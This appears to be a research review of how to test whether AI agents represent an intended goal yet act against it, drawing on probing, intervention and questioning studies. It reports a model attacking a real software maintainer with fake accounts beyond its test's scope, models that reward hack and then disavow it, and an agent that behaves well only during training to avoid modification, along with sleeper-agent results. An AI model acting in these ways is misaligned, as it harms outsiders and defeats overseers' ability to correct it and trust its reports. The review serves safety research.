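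The researchers fitted probes to the model's activations just before it began to reason, to measure what it represented. Each probe used these activations and a square's coordinates to predict whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. On 11 by 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer classified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps were imprecise, but on average they placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions.

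Arghal and colleagues then checked whether each move was optimal on the true grid and whether it was optimal on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion needs some caution, because the true grid fitted the moves better than the decoded map did, at 86.9% averaged over the same grid sizes. If the model acted on the decoded map, that map should fit better. Arghal and colleagues suggest that they lost information by picking only the single most likely square for the agent and for the goal. When they allowed several candidates, the decoded maps did fit better than the true grid, but every extra candidate also makes more moves count as optimal. Some of the 57.9%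 must also be coincidence, since there are only four possible moves. Scoring the same mistakes against maps decoded from other grids would show how much.

Activation interchange was inconclusive. The researchers replaced activations with those from runs in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the choice of move only when they replaced activations in every layer at once. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had decoded the map, did not change the move.

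One of Arghal and colleagues' behavioral tests looks more like goal misgeneralization. They put a key on the grid but no locked door, which made the key useless. The language model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few wrong moves went toward the key. They guess that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. An agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* behaved similarly after training in mazes where keys were scarce and only opening chests earned a reward. Given plenty of keys, it tended to collect them all before opening the remaining chests.

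### The gap between decoded beliefs and moves

An overlapping team used a three-part method to measure the mismatch between belief and action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the same model fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a fixed 9 by 9 grid, and analyzed 3,194 moves.

1. Probes read the agent's position, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. Together they give a probability $q(s)$ for every possible state $s$, which serves as the decoded belief.
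2. A value model assigns a value $g$ to every state. It assumes that the agent takes action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{g(T(s,a))}$, where $T(s,a)$ is the state that the action leads to. Okcu and colleagues fitted $g$ to the moves that the agent actually made.
3. The belief-action gap of a move $a$ is the expected value that the agent gives up by not taking the best single move under its decoded belief:

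$$\max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big].$$

The average gap was 0.467 when they forced the model to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it reasoned. For a known state, a gap of 0.268 means that, under the value model, the best move is $e^{0.268}\approx1.3$ times as likely as the one the agent chose. Although the gap was smaller after reasoning, the agent's position was harder to decode. For states not seen in training, the probes placed the agent within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after it.

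The size of the belief-action gap deserves little weight. The value model predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, when guessing among four moves would give 25%, so errors in the estimated values could account for much of the gap. A more serious problem is that the values come from the agent's own behavior, so the gap measures inconsistency with the agent's usual choices rather than departure from the intended goal. If an agent always walked to the corner, the method would assign a high value to the corner and find almost no gap, however well the agent represented the cheese.

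Okcu and colleagues also questioned the model about the same grids in separate runs. In three illustrative cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen to move. They also tracked which move the model favored during its reasoning. In 161 instances its preference switched from an optimal move to a suboptimal one, and in 66 of these all six of its reports about the current state stayed correct. This is better evidence of a gap, although a model can represent where everything is without having computed the route.

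The model's earlier text affected its choice far more than edits to its activations did. A sentence saying that its second choice was correct switched its preference in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how strongly it favored its first choice. Adding a direction associated with a chosen move to its activations produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction.

### Playing against a predictable opponent

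Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, chose tasks with stated payoffs, which avoids having to infer an agent's values from its behavior. In the simplest one, three open-weight models repeatedly chose between actions A and B against an opponent who picked A or B with fixed probabilities. The prompt listed the payoffs and every past round. A linear probe read the opponent's probabilities $\hat b$ from the activations at the last token of the prompt. If $u(a,a')$ is the payoff for playing $a$ against $a'$, the best action under the decoded belief is

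$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_{a'}\hat b(a')\,u(a,a').$$

Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play. Acting on its decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. Playing $a^*$ would have scored higher than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

Much of this shortfall may be unrelated to beliefs about the opponent. In the example prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print, B yields 9.6 or 7.9 and A yields 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. If the payoffs are independent random numbers, one action is always better in half of all games, and a model that picks the worse action in those games has failed to compare four numbers. The decoded belief is also close to a simple count of the opponent's past moves, since a linear predictor that saw only the raw game history did nearly as well as the probe. Because the researchers themselves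 calculated the action from the decoded belief, their result shows that the activations contained enough information to play well, but not that the model had worked out the better action.

Two further experiments support this conclusion. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction moved the models' choices toward those they would make against such an opponent in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance, so the models do use the belief to some extent. When the researchers wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, the choices changed a lot, but payoffs did not consistently improve. They should have improved if the models' only problem was that they lacked access to the belief when choosing.

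### Deciding when to use a tool

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tested whether models call a tool when they need one. The tool was a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search engine for the 817 factual questions in the TruthfulQA dataset. They defined need separately for each model, counting it as needing the tool for a question if it got at least one of ten attempts wrong without it. The table gives the two kinds of mismatch as percentages of all questions.

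| Model | Arithmetic: needed, not called | Arithmetic: called, not needed | TruthfulQA: needed, not called | TruthfulQA: called, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5 | 12.0 | 18.7 | 23.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1 | 8.4 | 15.9 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0 | 15.0 | 20.1 | 12.7 |

In total, 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions showed a mismatch. Linear probes on the activations predicted need fairly well on arithmetic and less well on TruthfulQA, and other probes predicted whether the model was about to call the tool. Cheng and colleagues traced two models question by question and found that most mismatches occurred where the probe had predicted the need correctly. They call this a knowing-doing gap.

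The attribution depends on treating the probe's output as the model's own judgment. Any accurate predictor of need would lead to the same attribution to the second step, even one that used only the length of an arithmetic expression. Cheng and colleagues note that an arithmetic problem's difficulty is visible on its surface. They also found that the directions for need and for calling were nearly perpendicular at the last token in the late layers. But the table already implies that calls hardly followed need, with a correlation of only about 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic.

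It is also unclear whether every mismatch is a failure. More than 90% of Qwen3-8B's mismatches on arithmetic were unnecessary calculator calls, which did not reduce accuracy.

Using the probe to decide when to call the tool reduced mismatches on new questions. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, they fell from 41.6% to 9.4%, though never calling the calculator would have cut them to about 14.5%. The fall from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B is more impressive, because neither always nor never calling the tool would have achieved it. As with DFR, an added readout used information in the activations better than the network itself had.

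### An attack that a model called harmful when asked

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 test runs.

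Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They replayed the incident in simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. In separate runs from the same summaries, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

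Once about four facts were added, the model said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it kept attacking in every run. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. An explicit ban therefore affected its behavior far more than facts that led it to judge the attack harmful.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models.

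This evidence comes from the models' answers to questions and their written reasoning, not from probes. Asking a model about harm makes it consider harm, which it may not do in the middle of a task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may never have reached the conclusion it gave when asked. Probing the activations during the attack could test whether they encoded that the maintainer was real.

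When Mythos 5 did consider the maintainer, it often concluded, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the model reached that conclusion more often the further it had got with the task. They call this "motivated reasoning". It suggests that the model's stated view may shift to suit the task, instead of staying fixed while the model acts against it. The replays complicate this interpretation because they really were simulations, though Järviniemi and colleagues believe that this did not undermine their main findings on Mythos 5.

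They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking tests. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and Anthropic's later models did so in at most 1%. When Mythos 5 did not try, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. The later models mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. But they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so their restraint may not carry over to situations they take to be real.

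## What would show that an agent knows a goal and does not pursue it

People often sum up failures like these by saying that the agent knew what its designers wanted and did something else. That summary runs together four claims, each of which needs its own evidence. For the maze agent that passes the cheese on its way to the corner, they are:

1. Its network represents the cheese.
2. The agent can draw on that representation when it chooses its moves.
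3. It represents the cheese as the thing its designers want it to reach.
4. When the cheese and the corner lie in different directions, it gives the designers' goal little weight.

Mini and colleagues found channels in the agent's network that track the cheese, and they redirected the agent by editing those channels. The network therefore represents the cheese and uses that representation. But it very probably doesn't represent the cheese as something its designers want, because its only input is a picture of the maze. The reward changed the network's weights during training but never appeared in the picture, and nothing else carried information about the designers or their wishes. Distant cheese has little influence on the agent, but the agent can't be discounting its designers' wishes if it doesn't represent them.

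Language models are better candidates, because they learn from text in which people often state what they want, and an agent built on one usually has its instructions in the prompt. The table shows the most each method can establish.

| Method | The agent represents the goal object | It can draw on this when choosing | It represents the object as what designers intend | It gives this little weight in a conflict |
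|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Yes, if it beats suitable controls | No | Only if it reads the intention separately from the object | No |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes, with the same controls | Only that a new readout can | No | Suggestive, if new weights correct the choice |
| Intervention on activations | Yes, if behavior changes as predicted | Yes | Only if it changes the represented intention and leaves the object alone | Yes, if researchers also measure the pull of the rival goal |
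| Direct question | Partly, for agents that use language | No | Yes, at the time of the answer | Only together with a recorded choice |

To probe for the designers' intention, researchers would have to vary it independently of the key. They could run an agent on the same grid many times, telling it to fetch the key in half of the runs and to leave the key alone in the other half, and test whether a probe can distinguish the two halves. A probe that only locates the key could not distinguish them. Even a probe that does might only be detecting the wording of the instruction.

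### Information and use in philosophical accounts

Many philosophers of cognitive science don't count information alone as representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this view into tests for language models. On this account, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. For example, BERT might classify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it mistakes "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation requires BERT to represent parts of speech, use them to classify the sentence, and misrepresent this one.

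A successful probe is enough to show information. If $Z$ is the property, $h$ the activations and $L$ the probe's expected loss, then

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)\;\ge\;H(Z)-L,$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property without the activations and $H(Z\mid h)$ is what remains with them. A yes-or-no property with even odds has an uncertainty of 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits. A failed probe sets no upper limit, because a better one might have a lower loss.

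To show that a model uses a property it represents, researchers have to intervene on its activations. Harding asks for a change that makes every plausible probe less certain of the property, leaves everything else unchanged and makes the output worse. The change has to affect every plausible probe because nobody knows how the later layers decode the property. Researchers also have to intervene to meet the requirement that activations could be wrong, for example by writing a false cheese location into the maze agent's channels.

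Under Harding's criteria, a network represents something for a task only if it uses that information for the task. This is awkward for neglected goals, because it makes an agent that represents a goal without ever using it impossible by definition. For example, if an agent's task is to reach the corner, and erasing the cheese from its activations never makes it worse at that, then the network doesn't represent the cheese for that task, even if a probe finds it easily.

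Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying representation to single tasks. A map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, not just how they make one trip. Yetman proposes four conditions that together suffice for representation: the internal state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behavior. So an agent that ignores the cheese in one maze can still represent it, as long as the same activations guide the agent's behavior in other mazes.

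Yetman also rejects the idea that a correct representation has to explain success. Someone who orients a map the wrong way will reliably get lost, even though the same map could have guided them correctly. Similarly, an agent could use an accurate representation of the intended goal to work against it.

Neither Harding's nor Yetman's account settles what an agent's goals are. Harding deals with properties of inputs. Yetman covers only belief-like representations, which are meant to fit the world, and not desire-like ones, which the world is meant to fit. The cheese channels could meet all of Yetman's conditions as a record of where the cheese is, but whether reaching the cheese is a goal depends on which outcomes the agent steers toward.

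Neuroscientists use the word "representation" just as loosely. Pohl, Barack and colleagues (2026) propose separate terms for a neural response that is sensitive to a feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, or functional, meaning that the brain uses it downstream. A probe tests sensitivity. The cheese channels are both sensitive and functional, but they aren't invariant to the rest of the maze, since they carry more than the cheese's location.

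Representing something as what the designers intend is closer to having a belief, for which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets stricter criteria. A belief-like representation should be accurate on questions where the model should have true beliefs, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. Each criterion can be met to a greater or lesser degree. To show why accuracy isn't enough, Herrmann and Levinstein examine probes that other researchers had trained to separate true statements from false ones. The training data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but no negations. When they added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

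A probe for the designers' intention could fail in the same way. In most data, what the designers want is also what earns reward and what the instructions mention. A useful test would need cases where these differ, such as an instruction that mentions an object only to rule it out.

### Correct answers and wrong actions

The easiest way to find out whether a language model can tell what its designers want is to ask it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores, yet disavowed such strategies when asked about them. METR, which tests AI models, concludes that the models understood what users wanted and seem misaligned with it. Such answers are good evidence that a model can work out its designers' wishes, but weaker evidence that it had done so while it was cheating, a difficulty that also affects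 Mythos 5's answers about its attack. A model may also have learned to condemn cheating whenever the subject comes up.

Timing is less of a problem when a model writes down its judgment just before it acts. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had a model play a game in which it repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards. The model calculated a score for each option, combining the option's rewards so far with a bonus for having rarely been tried, and then had to act on the scores. The correct option scored highest in 89% of the calculations, but the model didn't reliably choose it. Schmied and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing. Ignorance can't explain a wrong choice that directly follows a correct calculation. But the model need not have preferred another goal, since a habit of repeating whatever has already been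 rewarded would have the same effect.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, compared systems' answers with their actions in 19,663 situations from simulated households, text games, customer service, web browsing and similar settings. For each situation, they asked a system what to do next and, separately, factual questions such as what the agent is carrying or whether its last action succeeded. Most of the 18 systems pick from a list of options in a single pass and write no reasoning. For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system answered every factual question correctly.

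The high percentages are less striking given that these six systems answered every question correctly in 83% to 94% of all situations. If misreading had no effect on their actions, about the same share of their wrong actions would have followed correct answers. The share was lower for all six, so misreading did make wrong actions more likely. JEV, a commercial system, acted wrongly in 21% of the situations where it had all the facts right and in 38% of the others.

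Li and colleagues also provide a test of whether a set of questions could ever justify blaming the decision. Let $G(s)$ be the set of right actions in situation $s$, and let $S$ contain all the situations that share the same correct answers. The questions are sufficient for that group if

$$\bigcap_{s\in S}G(s)\neq\emptyset,$$

which means that a single action is right in all of them. Suppose the questions establish that the agent holds a key, but not whether the door is to its left or its right. An agent could then answer everything correctly and still have no basis for choosing. Comparing situations in pairs isn't enough. If the right actions are left or up in one situation, up or right in another, and left or right in a third, every pair has an action in common but the three together have none.

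In generated situations that pass this test, several models could answer every factual question, and could choose the right action every time when given only the facts. When they had to extract the facts from the agent's history and then choose, their scores fell by 20 to 45 points. A program that worked out the action from a model's own answers was right at least 96% of the time. The errors came from failing to combine known facts, and no rival goal is needed to explain them.

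In the situations from the original benchmark, systems often lacked something other than the correct answers. Adding those answers to the prompt raised accuracy by at most 7 points for all but two systems. In ALFWorld, a text simulator of household tasks, stating the next sub-goal raised JEV's accuracy by 16 points, while no set of facts raised it by more than 5.

An agent that describes its situation correctly and then acts wrongly may just have failed to work out the next step. Before concluding that it gives the intended goal little weight, researchers should check whether it succeeds on matched tasks where no other goal competes.

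### Rival readings of a decodable goal

If a probe finds the intended goal in the activations of an agent that competently pursues something else, the information may be unused, left over from pretraining or passed along from the input. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order and trained alongside an expert it could follow. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and collected repeated penalties. A probe could probably detect the penalties in the agent's activations, since its inputs included its past rewards, but that would hardly show that the agent knew it was going wrong. Following the expert had worked so well in training that the agent may never have learned to respond to penalties.

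Proving that information is unused is difficult because an intervention can fail for other reasons. In one experiment on the grid agent that had to fetch a key, Okcu and colleagues replaced a small part of the activations from the last few words of its reasoning with the corresponding part from another decision. The agent never switched to the other decision's move. When they replaced all of these activations, it switched in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. The narrower edit had missed something that affects the move, and they rightly don't conclude that the information they targeted is unused.

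A second possibility is that the agent uses the information for another purpose. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* mentions in a footnote that training can build information about the training objective into a system without making that objective part of the system's goal. The information might, for example, shape the system's expectations about which tasks it will face. Changing it could well change the agent's behavior, so an effect on behavior doesn't rule this possibility out. The direction of the effect is more informative. If reaching the cheese is one of the agent's goals, changing the cheese's location in the agent's representation should draw the agent to the new location, not just alter its path.

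The agent may also have the intended goal but give it too little weight. The goal then affects the agent's choices, but a stronger influence can outweigh it, as when the agent heads for the corner instead of distant cheese. Gradually weakening that influence should make the agent choose the intended goal more often.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expect that advanced systems could learn several goals at once, some aligned with human preferences and some not. One example is a system that wants both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its notion of honesty differs slightly from ours, its search for profitable strategies will probably turn up some that it counts as honest and we don't. Such a system would act against the intended goal even if it gave its own notion of honesty a lot of weight. Behavior that conflicts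 with the intended goal can therefore come from a slightly wrong representation of that goal as well as from giving it too little weight.

### Goals that an agent models without adopting

An agent might also model what its designers want while pursuing something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization* distinguishes two ways a learned system that searches for good actions can take in its training objective. In "internalization", training adjusts the system's own objective until it robustly matches the training objective. In "modeling", the training objective becomes part of the system's model of the world, and its own objective may remain different. In this case, the system can get information about the training objective from its inputs, such as text about how people train AI systems.

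The paper illustrates the danger with a robot on a 3 by 3 grid. The designers want the robot to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. The first two runs are training, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, training permanently changes its goal to A. The robot would then reach B only once, instead of the three times it can manage by going to A until training ends. A robot that understands this therefore does what the designers want throughout training.

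During those two runs, the designers' goal completely determines where the robot goes. If researchers edited its activations so that it believed the designers' goal was a different corner, it would go there instead. The designers' goal can thus have a large causal effect on the robot's behavior even though the robot has not adopted it and values it only as a way to avoid modification. To distinguish this case from an underweighted goal, researchers would have to change what the agent expects to happen to it. When the agent no longer expects modification, an underweighted goal should still influence its behavior about as much as before, while a goal that it merely models should lose its influence.

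The paper gives three conditions for such deception: the system's objective must extend beyond the current round of training, the system must model that training selects for a particular objective, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. There is no evidence that the maze agent meets any of them.

In an older version of the argument, programmers write a superintelligent machine's goal by hand and make a mistake. The machine might come to understand what they meant better than they do, but it would still act on the goal they wrote, unless that goal already included a correct instruction to defer to what they meant. The programmers can't use the machine's understanding to correct the goal in advance, because the machine doesn't have that understanding yet when they write the goal.

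Ngo and colleagues extend this reasoning to trained networks, whose goals are neither written by hand nor chosen by the networks themselves. The training algorithm favors goals that produce a low loss and suit its built-in biases, such as a preference for simplicity. Those goals may stay the same even if the network understands its designers better.

Ngo and colleagues define planning toward internally represented goals as consistently selecting behavior by predicting whether it will lead to a favored set of outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned models. One estimates the current state, another predicts how actions will change it, and a third predicts the reward in each state. PlaNet simulates many sequences of actions and refines its plan toward those with the highest predicted reward. In such an agent, the state model could accurately represent what the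 designers want while the reward model gives high scores to something else. Better predictions would then only make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Most networks have no separate reward model to inspect, and Ngo and colleagues treat how much these networks plan toward internal goals as an open question.

*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* calls it possible but implausible that GPT-4 understands human morality without caring about it. In Barnett's view, the simpler explanation for its apparently ethical behavior is that alignment generalizes well, much as one would expect in a person. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether GPT-4's behavior should make researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had long considered alignment very hard, think it is easier. The disagreement is over what follows from an AI system understanding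 human values, and the post stresses that it isn't accusing the researchers of having expected AI systems to misunderstand those values.

Barnett's argument is reasonable for a model that behaves well in many different situations. It is weaker for models that cheat and then disavow it, because their behavior already differs from what they say users want. Good behavior under supervision is also weak evidence that an agent pursues a goal rather than only modeling it, since the robot on the grid behaves well under supervision too.

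### How far the evidence should move an observer

The following numbers are invented, but they show how much different observations can be worth. Suppose that a decodable goal is either knowledge that the agent can draw on or unused residue, and that an observer starts with odds of 1 to 4 in favor of knowledge, a probability of 20%. A probe would succeed with probability 0.95 if the agent had the knowledge and 0.8 if there were only residue. The second figure is high because probes can read so many features that networks don't use. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

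$$\frac14\times\frac{0.95}{0.8}\approx0.30.$$

The successful probe raises the probability of knowledge only from 20% to 23%. Next, the observer sees the agent use the information for another task, which has a probability of 0.7 if the agent has the knowledge and 0.1 if the information is residue. If the two observations are independent under each hypothesis, the odds become

$$0.30\times\frac{0.7}{0.1}\approx2.1,$$

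a probability of about two thirds.

With these numbers, a failed probe would have been more informative than a successful one. The odds would have dropped to $\frac14\times\frac{0.05}{0.2}\approx0.06$, or a probability of about 6%. This assumes the probe would find nearly all the knowledge that is there, which is doubtful for a linear probe on a feature like XOR.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the agent uses the information only for another purpose. The table adds this possibility and gives it half the initial weight of residue. Each observation is as probable under it as under knowledge of the goal.

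| | Knowledge of the goal | Residue | Another purpose only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weight | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Probability that the probe succeeds | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Probability of use in another task | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 1.33 |
| Final probability | 29% | 14% | 57% |

Knowledge is still about twice as likely as residue, but its probability is now only 29%. Seeing the agent use the information in another task is strong evidence against residue, but it is no evidence about whether the agent has the intended goal. To test that, the observer needs to look for behavior that is more likely if the agent has the goal, such as heading for the object once the rival goal is out of reach.

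### Repair and relearning

If an agent represents the intended goal and merely underweights it, changing a few weights should be enough to redirect it, as DFR does for classifiers. This requires that the representation reach the part of the network that chooses actions, since networks can lose features before that point. The agent's other abilities must work for the intended goal as well as for the old one. Finally, the retraining data must include enough cases where the two goals conflict, or retraining will not favor the intended goal over the old one.

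An agent built like PlaNet could meet all three conditions. Suppose its reward model is a weighted sum of features of the state, with a weight of 4 on being in the corner and 1 on being at the cheese. Refitting the weights on episodes with the cheese away from the corner would change what the agent plans for, but not its predictions or its search. In a network without separate parts for reward, prediction and search, the same parameters may both draw the agent to the corner and help it find routes.

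Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization partly by how easily a model can be tuned. They call a model capable of a task if people can tune it to do the task well quickly, compared with training it from scratch, for example by improving the prompt or training it on a small amount of data. A model misgeneralizes its goal if it is capable of the intended task in a new setting but its behavior there fits a different goal. They describe this definition of capability as provisional. Their definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require the model to represent the intended goal internally or to want to pursue it.

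Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, is one example. Its prompt contained ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $x+y-3$, each with exactly two unknowns. When researchers gave it $6+2$, it asked "What's 6?" before answering correctly, so it could do the sum. Adding a few examples without unknowns to the prompt would probably have stopped the needless question.

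Quick relearning doesn't prove that the agent already knew the goal, because the new data may have taught it the goal, as happened with hair color on CelebA. General-purpose features can also make a new task easy to learn. For example, filters trained only on handwritten digits could distinguish coats from dresses.

Control goals would help, much as random labels do for probes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an untrained network needs 10,000 episodes to learn to reach the cheese wherever it is, and that the corner-seeking agent needs 200. The agent's skill at finding routes could explain the whole difference. If the agent needs 220 episodes to learn to reach an object it has never encountered, then hardly any of the reduction is specific to cheese. If it needs 5,000, it probably represented the cheese already. To test whether it represented the cheese as a goal, the control should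 be an object that was common in the training mazes but never affected the reward.

An agent that models its designers' goal without adopting it might be the quickest to retrain, because it can already work out what the new training rewards. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers taught language models to behave well in training and badly once the date in the prompt indicated deployment. In the largest models, the bad behavior often survived safety training. A convincing test of whether retraining worked would therefore have to include situations where the agent has no reason to think anyone is still training or checking it.
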